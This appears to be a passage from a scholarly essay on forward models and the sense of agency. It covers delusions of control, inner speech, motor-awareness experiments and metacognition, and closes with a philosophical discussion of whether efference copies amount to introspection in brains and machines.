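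Many of the studies also grouped patients who had delusions of control with patients who heard voices or believed that others were inserting thoughts into their minds. Carruthers therefore calls the results suggestive and wants the studies repeated with people who have delusions of control as a separate group.

Even a clear failure of prediction would explain only part of the delusion. *Agency and Anxiety* quotes a man who said that a computer in his brain was turning him left and right. A mismatch could explain why his turns felt as if they came from outside, but not why he blamed a computer. Blakemore and colleagues add a second fault in how the patient evaluates beliefs, so the comparator accounts only for the strange experience, not for the patient's delusional interpretation of it.

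### Voices and inserted thoughts

Frith and others extended the account to hearing voices. Much human thinking takes the form of inner speech, or talking silently to oneself. If inner speech uses some of the same machinery as talking aloud, it may also produce efference copies. A failure to predict the inner voice could make it seem like another person's.

*Fractured Phenomenologies* (2008), by the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, reviews some of the evidence that inner speech and speaking aloud share machinery. People make the same kinds of error with tongue-twisters such as "unique New York" whether they say them silently or aloud. Ford and Mathalon (2004) found that healthy people's auditory cortex became less responsive both when they talked and when they used inner speech. In patients prone to hearing voices, it did not become less responsive in either case. Other researchers found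 that activity in the primary auditory cortex rose while patients were hearing voices.

An efference copy would reduce the response to inner speech, but general inhibition, like the cricket's while it sings, could have the same effect, so the reduced response does not show that the brain predicts particular words. Evans and colleagues (2000) found that patients who heard voices could use inner speech normally when asked to. They were as good as other patients at judging silently whether written words rhymed or sounded the same. The fault may therefore affect only spontaneous inner speech. The tasks may also have suppressed the fault temporarily, since occupying inner speech is known to reduce voices.

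Inserted thoughts are harder to explain. One patient reported that thoughts like "Kill God" entered his mind but belonged to a man called Chris. A movement has sensory consequences that a forward model can predict, but a thought has no obvious ones. To predict the thought that the grass looks cool, the system would apparently need an earlier state with much the same content, such as an intention to think that thought. People probably don't form such an intention before every thought.

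It is also unclear why a mind would need to predict its own thoughts. The visual system has to distinguish the eye's own movement from movement in the scene, but a mind does not normally receive other people's thoughts. The philosopher John Campbell suggested that predicting thoughts might keep a train of thought coherent. Gallagher objected that people can do this by attending to their conscious thoughts. In any case, checking that one thought follows sensibly from another would not establish who was thinking them.

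Another proposal is that a thought seems alien when it lacks a sense of agency. Langland-Hassan points out that a tune can run through someone's head without their feeling that they caused it, yet people don't conclude that the tune belongs to someone else. He thinks a theory of inserted thoughts has to explain why those thoughts seem alien when such tunes do not.

### A filter without a comparison

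Langland-Hassan removes the need to predict thoughts by changing how the cancellation works. He contrasts a comparator with a filter, and a row of three light-sensitive cells can illustrate the difference. At first only the middle cell is on, so the row reads 0 1 0. When the eye turns right, the light should move to the left-hand cell, giving 1 0 0. A comparator copies that expected pattern and checks the actual input against it. A filter uses the present input and the motor command to issue an instruction to switch off the left-hand cell, without copying the expected pattern.

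| Input after the eye turns | Comparator | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0, as expected | Match, so it passes nothing on | Passes nothing on |
| 1 0 1, with a new light on the right | Passes on the new light | Passes on the new light |
| 0 0 0, because the light has gone out | Detects that an expected light is missing | Passes nothing on |

The two mechanisms cancel equally well in the first two rows but differ in the third, where the filter gives the same output as when everything goes as expected. A filter can therefore prevent a system from being distracted by its own movements without determining whether the expected input arrived. It produces no match signal, so if the brain uses filters, the sense of agency can't come from a match.

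Langland-Hassan holds that agency consists in the pattern that filtering leaves in experience over time. Pressing gently on one side of an open eye makes the scene wobble, but a normal eye movement that shifts the image similarly does not. He proposes that inner speech involves auditory images, which return to later stages of thought as a kind of input. A filter normally weakens these images. When it fails, inner speech takes on some of the character of heard speech, though it still has much less sound than a real voice.

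Such an experience would not clearly belong to either category, and patients might describe it as a voice or as an inserted thought. The surveys he cites are consistent with this. Junginger and Frame (1985) asked 26 patients to rate their voices from 1 (entirely inside the head) to 10 (clearly outside it). Eleven gave ratings of 5 or lower. In a survey of 100 patients by Nayani and David (1996), 49% heard voices through their ears, 38% heard them in an internal space and 12% heard them in both places.

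The proposal avoids an implausible step because a filter needs only a signal that inner speech is under way and a rough indication of what to weaken. But patients experience most of their inner speech as their own, so the filter would have to fail intermittently. Langland-Hassan leaves the reason for this to later research, and he can only sketch what unfiltered inner speech would be like. The theory also applies only to thoughts with some sensory form, so it could not explain an inserted thought that involved no inner words or images.

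### Weighing several cues

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen (2008) objected more broadly that the comparator explains neither the feeling of agency nor the judgement of agency, which they treat as distinct. In their theory, the feeling comes from several cues, including predictions, sensory input and the setting, whose weights change with the situation. The judgement then also depends on what the person believes. They object to Daprati's experiment because it asked patients whether the hand on the screen was theirs, which is a question about ownership rather than agency.

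Part of their case concerns people who seem to feel agency without sensory feedback. Two patients, known as I.W. and G.L., lost the senses of touch and limb position in most of the body but still felt in control of it. Carruthers replies that both could see their movements, and that their sense of agency seems to disappear when they can't. After watching a video of her own gestures, G.L. said she had not felt in control of them at the time. I.W. told a story with his hands behind a screen and made 14 gestures in 20 seconds before announcing that he was starting to use his hands. This evidence is limited because it comes from two people and concerns gestures, which I.W. controls differently from other movements.

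Phantom limbs are a harder case for the comparator, since some amputees feel that they can move a missing hand, which sends no feedback. Carruthers suggests that the brain generates false feedback. One patient, when touched on the cheek, also felt the touch in his missing thumb, perhaps because neighbouring areas of cortex receive signals from the face and the hand. This could explain false sensations of touch, but Carruthers has no comparable explanation for the feeling that the missing hand is moving.

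Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, give the idea of multiple cues a mathematical form. They treat agency as a conclusion that the brain draws from uncertain evidence. If A stands for "I caused this", m for evidence from the motor system and s for evidence from the setting, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | m, s) ∝ P(m | A) P(s | A) P(A),

provided that the two kinds of evidence are independent once it is settled whether A is true. P(A) is how likely the person thought it was beforehand that she would be the cause.

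Suppose a light comes on just after someone presses a switch, and she reads a message on a screen saying that her partner turned it on. Beforehand, she thought each of them equally likely to be the cause. The motor evidence is nine times as likely if she did it, while the message is four times as likely if her partner did. The odds are 9 to 4 that she caused it, a probability of about 0.69. If the motor evidence is unreliable and only 1.5 times as likely if she did it, the same message outweighs it, and the probability that she caused the light to come on drops to about 0.27.

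Showing people a hint of an outcome just before it occurs can make them feel that they caused it, even if they did not move. Moore and Fletcher report that such hints have a stronger effect when the person does not control the movement. An indirect measure of agency gave this result too. People judge a voluntary action and its effect to be closer together in time than they are, and hints changed this judgement more when the movement was involuntary.

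Moore and Fletcher also cite an experiment by Desmurget and colleagues, who electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients during surgery. Weak stimulation of the parietal cortex made patients feel an intention to move, and stronger stimulation made them say they had moved, although they had not. Strong stimulation of the premotor cortex made patients move without noticing. Moore and Fletcher argue that the comparator account cannot explain the first result, because there was no movement to compare with a prediction. The result counts against the strict version but fits the other reading of Libet's finding, that a prediction is enough for the experience of acting.

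Carruthers's main objection to the weighting theory is that it may be impossible to test. If researchers can choose the weights after seeing the results, the theory will fit any result. The Bayesian version can answer this objection because it requires each cue's weight to depend on its reliability. In research on perception, Ernst and Banks added noise to what people saw of an object and found that touch then had more influence on their estimates of its size, as the theory predicts. Moore and Fletcher acknowledge that the evidence for agency is still indirect and propose a similar experiment that would vary the reliability of two agency cues independently. Until someone does this, the Bayesian theory explains more of the findings but does not yet predict the size of the effects.

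The comparator can also be one part of a larger theory. *Narrators and comparators* (Bayne and Pacherie, 2007) uses it to explain the experience of acting, and uses people's stories about themselves to help explain their judgements. *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) describes the experience as an interplay between prediction before the action and inference after it. In these theories, an efference copy provides early evidence about who acted, but other evidence can outweigh it.

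### The source of an input and the reason for an action

When the comparator finds a match, the system gains evidence that its own command caused the input. This evidence is fallible, as shown by the tones that happened to coincide with a button press. It also does not indicate which movement the person made, because reaches of 10 cm and 20 cm both leave a remainder of zero if they go as predicted. The prediction contains the distance, but a process that receives only the result of the comparison cannot recover it.

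The result contains even less information about the person's reasons. The same reach can serve different purposes and still produce the same match, just as a flash and a habit can lead to the same eye movement and the same efference copy. A process that classifies the touch of the cup as self-produced has information about the source of the sensation, but it would need another signal to identify the plan behind the movement.

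A system can cancel an input without representing itself as the source. A cricket's nervous system inhibits its hearing during each wing stroke, but we need not suppose that it represents the song as its own. If a human comparator contributes to the thought "I did that", some further process has to treat the match between predicted and actual feedback as evidence about the person.

Delusions of control suggest that people know their intentions in another way. According to Blakemore and colleagues, the patient whose fingers pick up the pen has a faulty prediction and does not feel that he is acting. He is still aware of his goal and his intention to move, so this awareness cannot depend on a match between what he predicted and what he felt.

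## How much of their own motor control people can report

Patients with delusions of control still know what they meant to do. It is less clear how much anyone knows about the steps between a goal and the finished movement. To find out, researchers secretly change a task while participants are moving, then compare how participants correct the movement with what they say about it.

### Drawing with a hidden hand

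Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, asked 13 people to draw lines straight ahead on a graphics tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed a computer's image of the line. The image was accurate on some trials, but on others the computer tilted the line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to the left or right. With a 10-degree tilt to the right, a 20 cm line would end about 3.5 cm too far to the right unless the person steered left.

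The participants consistently steered against the tilt so that the line they saw ran straight ahead. When the experimenters asked after each trial which way the hand had moved, the participants grossly underestimated how far it had strayed from straight ahead. Nine misjudged the direction, and four answered in the correct direction. In a second session, they closed their eyes and drew the direction in which they thought the hand had gone. They were still inaccurate, so difficulty putting an angle into words could not fully explain their errors.

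In Fourneret and Jeannerod's experiment, the participants' motor controllers sent commands that took the hand to one side, but most participants could not say which side. They had informational access to the error on the screen but could not reliably report the correction. Fourneret and Jeannerod suggest that people "are not aware of signals generated by their own movements", but the data do not quite show this. The participants were looking at a straight line and may have trusted their eyes over the feeling in their hand. The corrections also did not require a good estimate of the hand's direction, because the controller could straighten the line by reacting to the error on the screen.

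*Forward Modeling Mediates Motor Awareness* (Carota, Desmurget and Sirigu, 2010) describes other distortions that people correct without noticing. Turner and colleagues had 13 people follow a target with a joystick. Between sessions, they varied how far the joystick had to move to take the cursor 20 cm across the screen, from 6 cm to 24 cm. Nobody seemed aware of the change. Malfait and Ostry used a force that pushed the arm off course. People missed the target and noticed the force when it came on abruptly, but when it built up gradually to the same strength, they corrected for it, hit the target and didn't notice it. Carota and colleagues infer that people are aware mainly of what they intend, and that they become aware of the movement's details only when a correction fails.

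### Correcting before noticing

People may also notice a change only after they have begun to correct for it. Castiello and colleagues (1991) sometimes moved a target without warning while people were reaching for it, and the participants began to correct their reach before they were aware that the target had jumped. Blakemore and colleagues put the delay between correction and awareness at more than 200 milliseconds, while Sarrazin, Cleeremans and Haggard (2007), in *How do we know what we are doing?*, put it at about 300. Corrections in such experiments typically begin 100 to 150 milliseconds after the jump, so people would become aware of the jump roughly 300 to 450 milliseconds after it.

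Some of that gap may be the time people need to signal that they noticed. Goodale and colleagues avoided this problem by moving the target several degrees during a saccade, when people see poorly. Participants never noticed the jump but still redirected the hand to the new position.

Knoblich and Kircher asked people to draw circles while watching a dot that reproduced the pen's movement. The experimenters changed the dot's speed relative to the pen's, and participants had to lift the pen as soon as they detected a change. According to Blakemore and colleagues, participants adjusted their drawing speed well before they lifted the pen.

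### Commands without sensation

The experiments so far do not separate awareness of motor commands from awareness of sensory feedback. People who have lost sensation in their limbs can help separate the two, because they still send commands. Fourneret and colleagues (2002) tested one such patient on a task in which her movements conflicted with what she saw. She adjusted her movements but could not report the conflict. If people could directly report their motor commands, she should have been able to say that she had steered to one side.

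Evidence from paralysed hands seems to suggest the opposite. According to Physiology News, an inflated blood-pressure cuff around the upper arm cuts off the blood supply below it. After 30 to 40 minutes, the forearm and hand are paralysed and numb, although people still feel that they have a hand there. In *Motor commands contribute to human position sense*, Gandevia, Smith and colleagues (2006) asked six people to match the position of the wrist. The group's conference abstract, *Motor commands can produce sensations of displacement of the hand* (2006), reports that the felt position of the paralysed hand changed when participants tried to contract its muscles. The hand had not moved and could send no signals, so the change must have come from the motor command.

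This effect does not occur everywhere. An earlier study by McCloskey and Torda (1975) suggested that people do not feel a paralysed limb move when they try to move it. The people whose eyes were paralysed with curare also saw no illusory movement. *The contribution of motor commands to position sense* compared two joints in people who could still contract their muscles. Contracting the wrist muscles made people feel that the wrist had shifted, but contracting the elbow muscles produced no such illusion by either of two measures.

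Carota and colleagues propose that a command makes people aware that they are moving, but that they need sensory feedback to know whether the movement is going as expected. This could reconcile the two findings. Their main example is G.L., who cannot feel her limbs move. When she bent her finger at times she chose, she knew that she was moving it but could not tell whether it was moving as she intended. In another experiment, she pressed with one hand and matched the force fairly accurately with the other, so she also had some information about how hard she was pressing.

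The account fits the paralysed hand, which seems to move because no feedback contradicts the command. It explains less about the patient who missed the conflict. She could not feel her hand, but she could see the result of her movement, which did not match her commands. To explain why she could not report the mismatch, the account needs a further assumption, for example that people can report that they sent a command, and perhaps how strong it was, but not its exact direction.

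Another possibility is that the brain weights its sources of information by reliability, as a Kalman filter does. With the paralysed hand, there is no signal from the limb to outweigh the motor command, whereas in the drawing task a clear view of the line could outweigh it. This predicts that the patient would describe her movements better if she could not see the line, though nothing would then correct her estimate.

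*Recalibration of hand position sense during unconscious active and passive movement* (Abdulkarim and Ehrsson, 2017) provides some evidence that vision can override information about motor commands. Participants watched a live video of their hand while an illusion led them to move the real, unseen hand 8 cm to the side without knowing it. In another condition, a machine moved the hand to the same place too slowly for them to notice. Participants judged their hand to be closer to its image after moving it themselves than after the machine had moved it. If they had relied mainly on information about commands, their estimates should have been more accurate when they moved the hand themselves.

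Some patients who are paralysed on one side of the body deny the paralysis, a condition called anosognosia. One patient, asked to clap, made the movement with one hand and insisted she was clapping. Carota and colleagues explain that such patients still send commands to the paralysed limb, but damage prevents the brain from comparing expected and actual feedback. The patient would then be in much the same position as G.L., aware of moving but unable to check. However, the command alone does not account for why some of these patients also explain away their failure, for instance by saying they are tired.

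### Feeling a movement that did not happen

In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), which Moore and Fletcher cited against the strict comparator account, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues stimulated patients' parietal cortex. Stimulation on the right gave patients a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot, while stimulation on the left made them want to move their lips or talk. A stronger current convinced them that they had moved, but recordings showed no muscle activity.

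Discover Magazine's *Found a part of the brain that makes you want to move* quotes one man who said after weak stimulation that he had wanted to roll his tongue but had not moved. After stronger stimulation, another exclaimed that his hand had moved. Desmurget attributes this to the stronger current reaching areas that simulate how the intended movement would unfold. Feedback from the body would normally confirm or contradict the simulation, but here it ran without that feedback.

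The patients whose mouths or limbs moved during premotor stimulation firmly denied having moved. Desmurget's team concluded that both the intention to move and the awareness of moving arise from parietal activity before the movement. This suggests that people become aware of a movement through a prediction, and that neither the movement nor the activity that drives the muscles is enough to make them aware of it.

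The division between the two areas is less clear in other experiments. Christensen, Lundbye-Jensen and colleagues (2010), in *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, blocked nerve signals to and from an arm or a leg, then stimulated motor areas with magnetic pulses through the skull. Stimulating the primary motor cortex and part of the premotor cortex made people feel movement in limbs that were still. Differences in the method and the exact area stimulated may explain why Desmurget's patients felt nothing when their premotor cortex was stimulated. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, stimulating the supplementary motor cortex, which helps to plan movements, can produce an urge to move, as stimulating the parietal cortex can.

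Damage to the parietal cortex also affects when people report an intention. Sirigu and colleagues (2004) used Libet's method, in which people watch a rotating spot and say where it was when they first wanted to press a button. Healthy people placed the desire about 239 milliseconds before the press, but patients with parietal damage placed it only about 50 milliseconds before. Muscle activity begins 110 to 120 milliseconds before such a press, so Carota and colleagues calculate that the patients became aware about 60 to 70 milliseconds after the movement had begun. They suggest that these patients had no prediction to report and had to wait for sensory feedback. The muscle timing comes from a different study, so the exact delay is uncertain.

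### Which signals reach awareness

In their 2002 paper, Blakemore and colleagues judged which parts of their model of motor control people are aware of. They called these judgments speculative.

| Part of the control system | Are people aware of it? |
|---|---|
| The goal and the desired state | Yes |
| The predicted state | Apparently yes |
| Motor commands and fine adjustments to them | No |
| The actual state of the limb | Only to a limited extent, and the brain itself has to estimate it |
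| Sensory consequences of the movement | Only to a limited extent |
| Results of comparing predictions with goals or feedback | Not while the movement achieves its goal |

Someone who picks up a cup knows that she wants to lift it without spilling or breaking it, but she is probably unaware of how she adjusts the width and force of her grip. In this example, she is aware of one state of the controller, the goal, but probably not of another, the command, which an efference copy records.

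The entry for the predicted state is hard to reconcile with the drawing experiment. If a participant steers left, her forward model should use a copy of the command to predict that her hand will go left. If she were aware of that prediction, she could correctly report which way her hand went. Blakemore and colleagues could reply that she is aware only of the predicted result, a straight line. The entry would then be consistent with the experiment, but people would be aware of much less than the forward model predicts.

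Blakemore and colleagues also thought that people would notice a mismatch between the intended and actual movement if it was large enough, but in 2002 nobody knew how large it had to be. Others have since measured this threshold, which depends heavily on the task.

### Confidence in movements people did not notice

People who say that nothing was wrong with their movement may be quite sure or slightly doubtful. Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, tested whether such doubts are accurate. In a brain scanner, 31 people used a joystick to move a cursor straight to a target, which took about two seconds. On 79% of trials, the computer turned the cursor's path to one side. After each movement, participants said whether the cursor had deviated and rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 5.

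The experimenters adjusted the size of the deviations until participants detected about two-thirds of them, at an average of about 20 degrees. Participants corrected all the deviations, including those they didn't detect. They also reported a deviation on 17% of the trials that had none.

Participants' confidence was more informative than their yes-or-no answers. Their average confidence was 4.63 when they correctly said there was no deviation and 3.69 when they said so wrongly. Confidence in these "no" answers also fell as the cursor strayed further from the straight path.

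The team then measured how well people's confidence used the available evidence. A measure called d′ describes how well someone distinguishes trials with a deviation from trials without one, and is zero if they are guessing. Meta-d′ is the value of d′ that would normally go with the observed confidence ratings if a person used all the evidence behind the first answer. Their ratio is

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′.

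If someone has a d′ of 1.6 but their confidence ratings fit a value of only 0.8, their M-ratio is 0.5. In the experiment, the ratio was 0.99 for "yes" answers and 0.96 for "no" answers. People's confidence therefore reflected nearly all the evidence behind their answers, even when they reported no deviation. The published version, Pereira's *Preserved Metacognition for Undetected Visuomotor Deviations* (2023), concludes that people can monitor a deviation even when they deny perceiving it.

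The cursor's largest distance from the straight path best predicted people's answers, but did not fully explain them. The participants detected 67% of the deviations, whereas someone who relied on that distance alone and made as many false reports would have detected only 42%. Pereira and colleagues suggest that participants also compared the cursor with a prediction based on an efference copy. That is possible, but they could also have noticed that the cursor did not match what they felt their hand doing on the joystick.

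These results challenge the idea that people barely monitor their movements, but they do not show that people can report everything the controller uses. An M-ratio near 1 means that confidence draws on nearly all the evidence used for the answer, but the ratio does not compare that evidence with the information used to correct the movement. The word "unaware" is also disputable, because participants were cautious about saying "yes" and may have suspected some of the deviations they did not report.

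Illness can also affect detection and confidence differently. *Going 'meta'*, a review of metacognition in functional neurological disorder, describes an experiment with a small group of patients who had movement symptoms but no structural damage to explain them. The patients corrected deviations less well than healthy people did, and the deviations had to be larger before they noticed them, but their confidence still tracked their accuracy. The experiment had too few trials to calculate an M-ratio.

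### How the question changes the answer

Some of the disagreement arises because the amount of evidence people need before they report a deviation depends on whether and how they are asked. For example, on a scale of evidence from 0 to 10, a person might mention a deviation without being asked only if the evidence reaches 8, but say "yes" to a direct question if it reaches 5.

| Evidence | Mentions a deviation unprompted | Answer to a direct question | Confidence in that answer |
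|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | High |
| 4 | No | No | Low |
| 6 | No | Yes | Low |
| 9 | Yes | Yes | High |

An interviewer would conclude that the participant noticed only the last deviation. Her answers to a yes-or-no question would show that she noticed one more, and her confidence ratings would also distinguish the second case from the first. Her evidence is the same whichever method the experimenter uses.

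Open-ended questions tend to give the lowest estimates of how much people can report. In *Exploring the time window for causal inference and the multisensory integration*, the experimenters rotated a cursor's path by up to 17.5 degrees without telling participants. In a structured interview afterwards, none reported noticing it. Direct questions about similar deviations gave a different result in *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*. Participants walked towards targets in virtual reality and accepted the movement on the screen as their own on about 96% of trials without a deviation, but on only 6% of trials with a 30-degree deviation. At about 15 degrees, they were equally likely to accept or reject it. These participants had to look for deviations on every trial, so the tasks differed in more than the form of the question.

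The threshold varies even when studies ask the same kind of question. In *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*, Fasola, Betka and colleagues (2026) report that the largest deviations people attributed to their own movement in earlier studies ranged from 6.5 to 15 degrees. In their own experiment, people steered a cursor either with a joystick or by leaning their whole body. The average threshold was about 27 degrees for the hand and 22 degrees for the body. The largest deviation tested was 30 degrees, so the experiment could not measure high thresholds very precisely. People with a high threshold for one kind of movement tended to have a high threshold for the other (correlation 0.71). Fasola and colleagues take this as evidence that awareness of movement relies largely on a process that does not depend on which part of the body moves.

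People also missed more deviations when the correction took them towards the midline of the body. Doing a second mental task at the same time made people slightly better at noticing deviations in this study, but worse at noticing medium-sized ones while walking. There is therefore no single angle beyond which people become aware of their corrections.

In a forced-choice test, the participant sees her real path next to a deviated version after each reach and picks which is hers, so she doesn't have to decide how much evidence is enough for a "yes". *Measuring conscious monitoring and metacognition at the start, middle and end* (Oancea and Chapman, 2024) examined awareness at different stages of a reach. Oancea's thesis concludes that people have a "remarkable blindness" to the properties of their movements but still have a sense of how well they performed. Awareness of the limb's position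 was poor at the start of the movement, possibly because planning the movement takes up attention.

Experiments also differ in what participants are asked to report. Fourneret and Jeannerod asked where the hand went, while Pereira and colleagues asked whether anything had disturbed the cursor. Pereira and colleagues' speculative explanation is that people can monitor only the size of a prediction error. Someone who knew only that the error was large could say with suitable confidence that something was wrong, without knowing which way her hand had gone. If this explanation is right, asking more sensitive questions about deviations would never reveal the hand's position.

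Some experimenters ask participants to repeat the movement instead of describing it. Johnson and Haggard (2005) found that after a target jumped unnoticed, people could reproduce the curved path their hand had taken to reach it. Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants did much worse at redrawing their movement with their eyes closed, perhaps because they had just seen a false image of it.

Researchers disagree about what a good reproduction shows. Carota and colleagues treat it as knowledge that the motor system has but that does not reach consciousness, while Sarrazin and colleagues use it as a measure of conscious awareness. A good reproduction does show that the information outlasts the correction and can guide a second movement, which is more than the steering loop needs. It does not show whether people could also use that information to describe the movement in words.

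When people reproduce a movement they have just made, they draw on what they expected to do as well as on what they did. In an experiment by Sarrazin and colleagues, seven students reached for a light that jumped 12 cm to the right on half the trials. Before each reach, they rated how strongly they expected a jump, and afterwards they retraced the path of their hand. In the retracing, they were more likely to exaggerate their correction if they had expected the jump and to understate it if they had not. A six-second delay before either the reach or the retracing also made them understate the correction more, but did not affect the correction itself.

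People's explanations of why they acted can be even less reliable. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no access to the processes behind their choices, and explain those choices with reasons that seem plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had mattered.

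Brain damage can produce a similar pattern. Some patients with frontal lobe damage pick up and use whatever objects they see, even when it is inappropriate. Blakemore and colleagues report that a patient asked why he did this may say he thought the examiner wanted him to. On their account, the sight of the object triggered the action, and the patient wrongly experiences the action as intended.

Even when people don't detect a change, their confidence can contain information that their answers leave out. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, experimenters secretly altered some of people's answers to political statements. Among the participants who detected neither of two alterations, 60% were less confident about the altered answers than about the unaltered ones.

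## Does a forward model make a system introspective?

In the movement experiments, people had informational access to something about their movements, but no introspective access to it. Anyone who thinks that a forward model makes a system introspective has to explain what would turn the first kind of access into the second. The argument could go like this:

1. The controller receives a copy of its own command.
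2. The copy carries information about a state of the controller.
3. The system uses the copy to regulate itself.
4. A signal that a system uses in this way represents the state it carries information about.
5. Access to a state is introspective if the system represents the state as its own and can use the representation widely.

The weak claim needs only the first three steps, because a usable copy that carries information about the controller is enough for informational access. The strong claim needs all five steps, as well as evidence, missing from the list, that the signals in a forward model meet the conditions in step 5.

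### What the copy regulates

The first step is true of crickets and electric fish, and an engineer can make it true of a machine, although Feldman and some supporters of active inference doubt that it holds for human movement. The second step needs a qualification. A command that lasts only an instant is an output of the controller, not a state, because a state has to persist long enough to affect what happens next. But a forward model keeps a record of recent commands to cope with delay, and that record is part of the controller's state.

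The phrase "regulate itself" in the third step is ambiguous, because it could mean regulating the plant or regulating the controller. When a person reaches for a cup, her nervous system uses the efference copy to steer her hand, which is part of the plant. The argument applies to the controller only if the signal changes how the controller works. The variance p in a Kalman filter does this, because the gain depends on it. A signal that marks a run of the model as imaginary would do it too, and so does the fly's cancelling signal, which changes how the fly's visual reflex responds. The third step is therefore true of some signals in some controllers, but not of an efference copy that only helps to locate a hand.

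### Carrying information and being about something

The fourth step moves from information to representation. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) deny that carrying information about something is enough to represent it. One of their examples is the bimetallic strip, two bonded metals that expand by different amounts when heated, so that the strip's bend varies reliably with the temperature. Following the philosopher William Ramsey, they argue that calling the bend a representation adds little to the explanation unless the system uses it as a stand-in for the temperature.

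A forward model passes this test, but it stands in for the plant. When someone reaches for a cup in the dark, the model's estimate takes the place of the hand she cannot see, and an error in the estimate can explain why she misses. The estimate can be right or wrong about the hand, and it is wrong if she tries to move the hand while it is strapped to the table.

The copy that feeds the model is a harder case. Suppose the hand is at 10 cm and the controller commands a movement of 5 cm, but a faulty connection changes the copy to 7 cm. The model predicts that the hand will reach 17 cm, but it reaches 15 cm. If the system uses the copy only to estimate the hand's position, the faulty input is enough to explain why that estimate was wrong, and we need not add that the copy misrepresents the command.

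A controller that tests its own actuator uses the copy differently, by comparing the command recorded in it with the movement that followed. If the copy records a command of 7 when the actual command was 5, and the hand moves 5, the controller concludes that a healthy actuator is working at about 71% of its strength. We have to mention the command to explain this mistake, because the controller was right about how far the hand moved and wrong about how far it had told the hand to move. The fourth step is therefore more plausible for this controller than for the one that only reaches for cups, even if both receive the same copy.

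Repeating a state is still different from describing it. Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain and act on descriptions of those values. Suppose a program stores the number 0.57 as its throttle setting and copies it to a second location. The program now has two stored numbers but no description of either. A reflective program could look up the variable's name ("throttle"), its type (a number) and which part of the program uses it.

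An efference copy resembles the second stored number. For introspection in the strong sense, Singh and colleagues require a second-order representation, which is one whose content is about another of the system's representations. They call this the second-order condition. A catalogue entry that reads "letter of 3 May, asks for payment" is about a letter in this way, while a photocopy only repeats what the letter says. A computation does not meet the condition merely by taking an internal state as its input, since every stage of a controller after the first does that.

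The condition is difficult to apply because philosophers disagree about what determines the content of a representation. Singh and colleagues list information, function, structural correspondence and later use as candidates, and do not choose among them. If later use determines content, the copy in the self-testing controller might well mean "the command was for 5 cm". Singh and colleagues suggest looking for evidence that the signal responds across the whole range of cases its supposed content covers, that later processes use it as information about the system's processing, and that it tracks that content rather than a cue that usually accompanies it.

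The Kalman filter's variance, p, looks more like information a system uses about its own processing than an efference copy does, because the filter uses p to set how much weight its own estimate gets. But a variance of 4 can be read in two ways. It could mean that the estimate of 15 cm is typically wrong by 2 cm, which is about a representation, or that the hand is probably within a few centimetres of 15 cm, which is about the hand. The gain is the same on both readings, so the filter's behaviour doesn't show which is correct.

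An extra process would make the first reading more plausible. Suppose the controller records its prediction errors, compares their average size with what p implies, and gives its forward model less weight when the errors are too large. A run of large errors is evidence that the model has become unreliable, even if it reveals nothing about where the hand is now. It is natural to say that this process evaluates the model. The process is still simple, though, and a critic could describe it as a feedback loop with an unusual plant.

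### Representing one's own actions

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy reaches the opposite conclusion, claiming that "any agent who represents its own actions must in some sense introspect" (quoted in Schwengerer 2018, *Self-Knowledge in a Predictive Processing Framework*). He exempts simple reflexes and homeostasis, such as keeping body temperature steady. He thinks the need to introspect arises in creatures that plan and consider outcomes that may never happen.

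Planning makes a forward model more useful, because a system can run the model on three possible commands, predict that the hand would end up at 15, 20 or 25 cm, and choose the command that brings the hand to the cup. But these predictions describe what the arm would do. A chess program compares possible moves in the same way without representing that it is comparing them. Hohwy's claim is true if "action" includes the intention behind the movement, but a forward model that predicts only the movement does not represent the action in that sense.

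In Hohwy's fuller account, the brain predicts its own experiences as well as what its senses will receive. Schwengerer gives the example of a woman who switches on a very bright lamp. She correctly predicts the bright light, but the experience is more intense than she expected. Changing her predictions about the lamp would only make them fit the input less well, so the remaining error has to change her model of her experiences instead. Schwengerer extends this structure to beliefs and desires, and admits that the result is incomplete.

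Whether or not the brain works like this, the proposal identifies what an ordinary forward model lacks. Such a model predicts, for example, where the hand will be, but not how confident the controller will be or which goal it will pursue next. Engineers could build models of either kind with the same mathematics, so prediction alone does not make a model introspective.

### When a state counts as the system's own

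The fifth step also requires the system to represent the state as its own. Suppose an engineer builds two identical robots and accidentally crosses the wires that carry their efference copies. Each robot's forward model then receives the other's commands, and both robots move badly. Nothing in a copy marks which robot it came from, and this was also true before the mistake, when the wiring ensured that each forward model received its own robot's copy.

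Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that genuine introspection rules out mistaking someone else's state for one's own. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. People can be wrong about whether they are hungry or merely bored, but someone who feels hunger does not wonder whether it is hers. Patients who attribute their own thoughts to another person make the reverse mistake, so they are not straightforward counterexamples.

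Philosophers disagree about where this immunity comes from. According to Zakharova, Sydney Shoemaker held that being in a mental state directly produces the belief that one is in it, without one having to identify oneself. Gareth Evans traced the immunity to the source of the information. A person who feels her arm move does not have to work out whose arm it is, because this sense normally informs her only about her own body. If someone connected the sense to another person's arm, Evans would say she no longer had that sense but only something resembling it. Shoemaker would say that if she could mistake the other person's arm for her own, some identification was involved all along.

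On Evans's view, efference copies are unusually good candidates for this kind of information, because another animal's commands do not normally travel along the same nerves. But ownership then requires very little. If a dedicated channel is enough, the cruise control's copy counts as its own, and this part of the fifth step adds almost nothing to informational access. If the system must also represent the difference between its own commands and someone else's, neither the crossed robots nor an ordinary, correctly wired controller meets the requirement.

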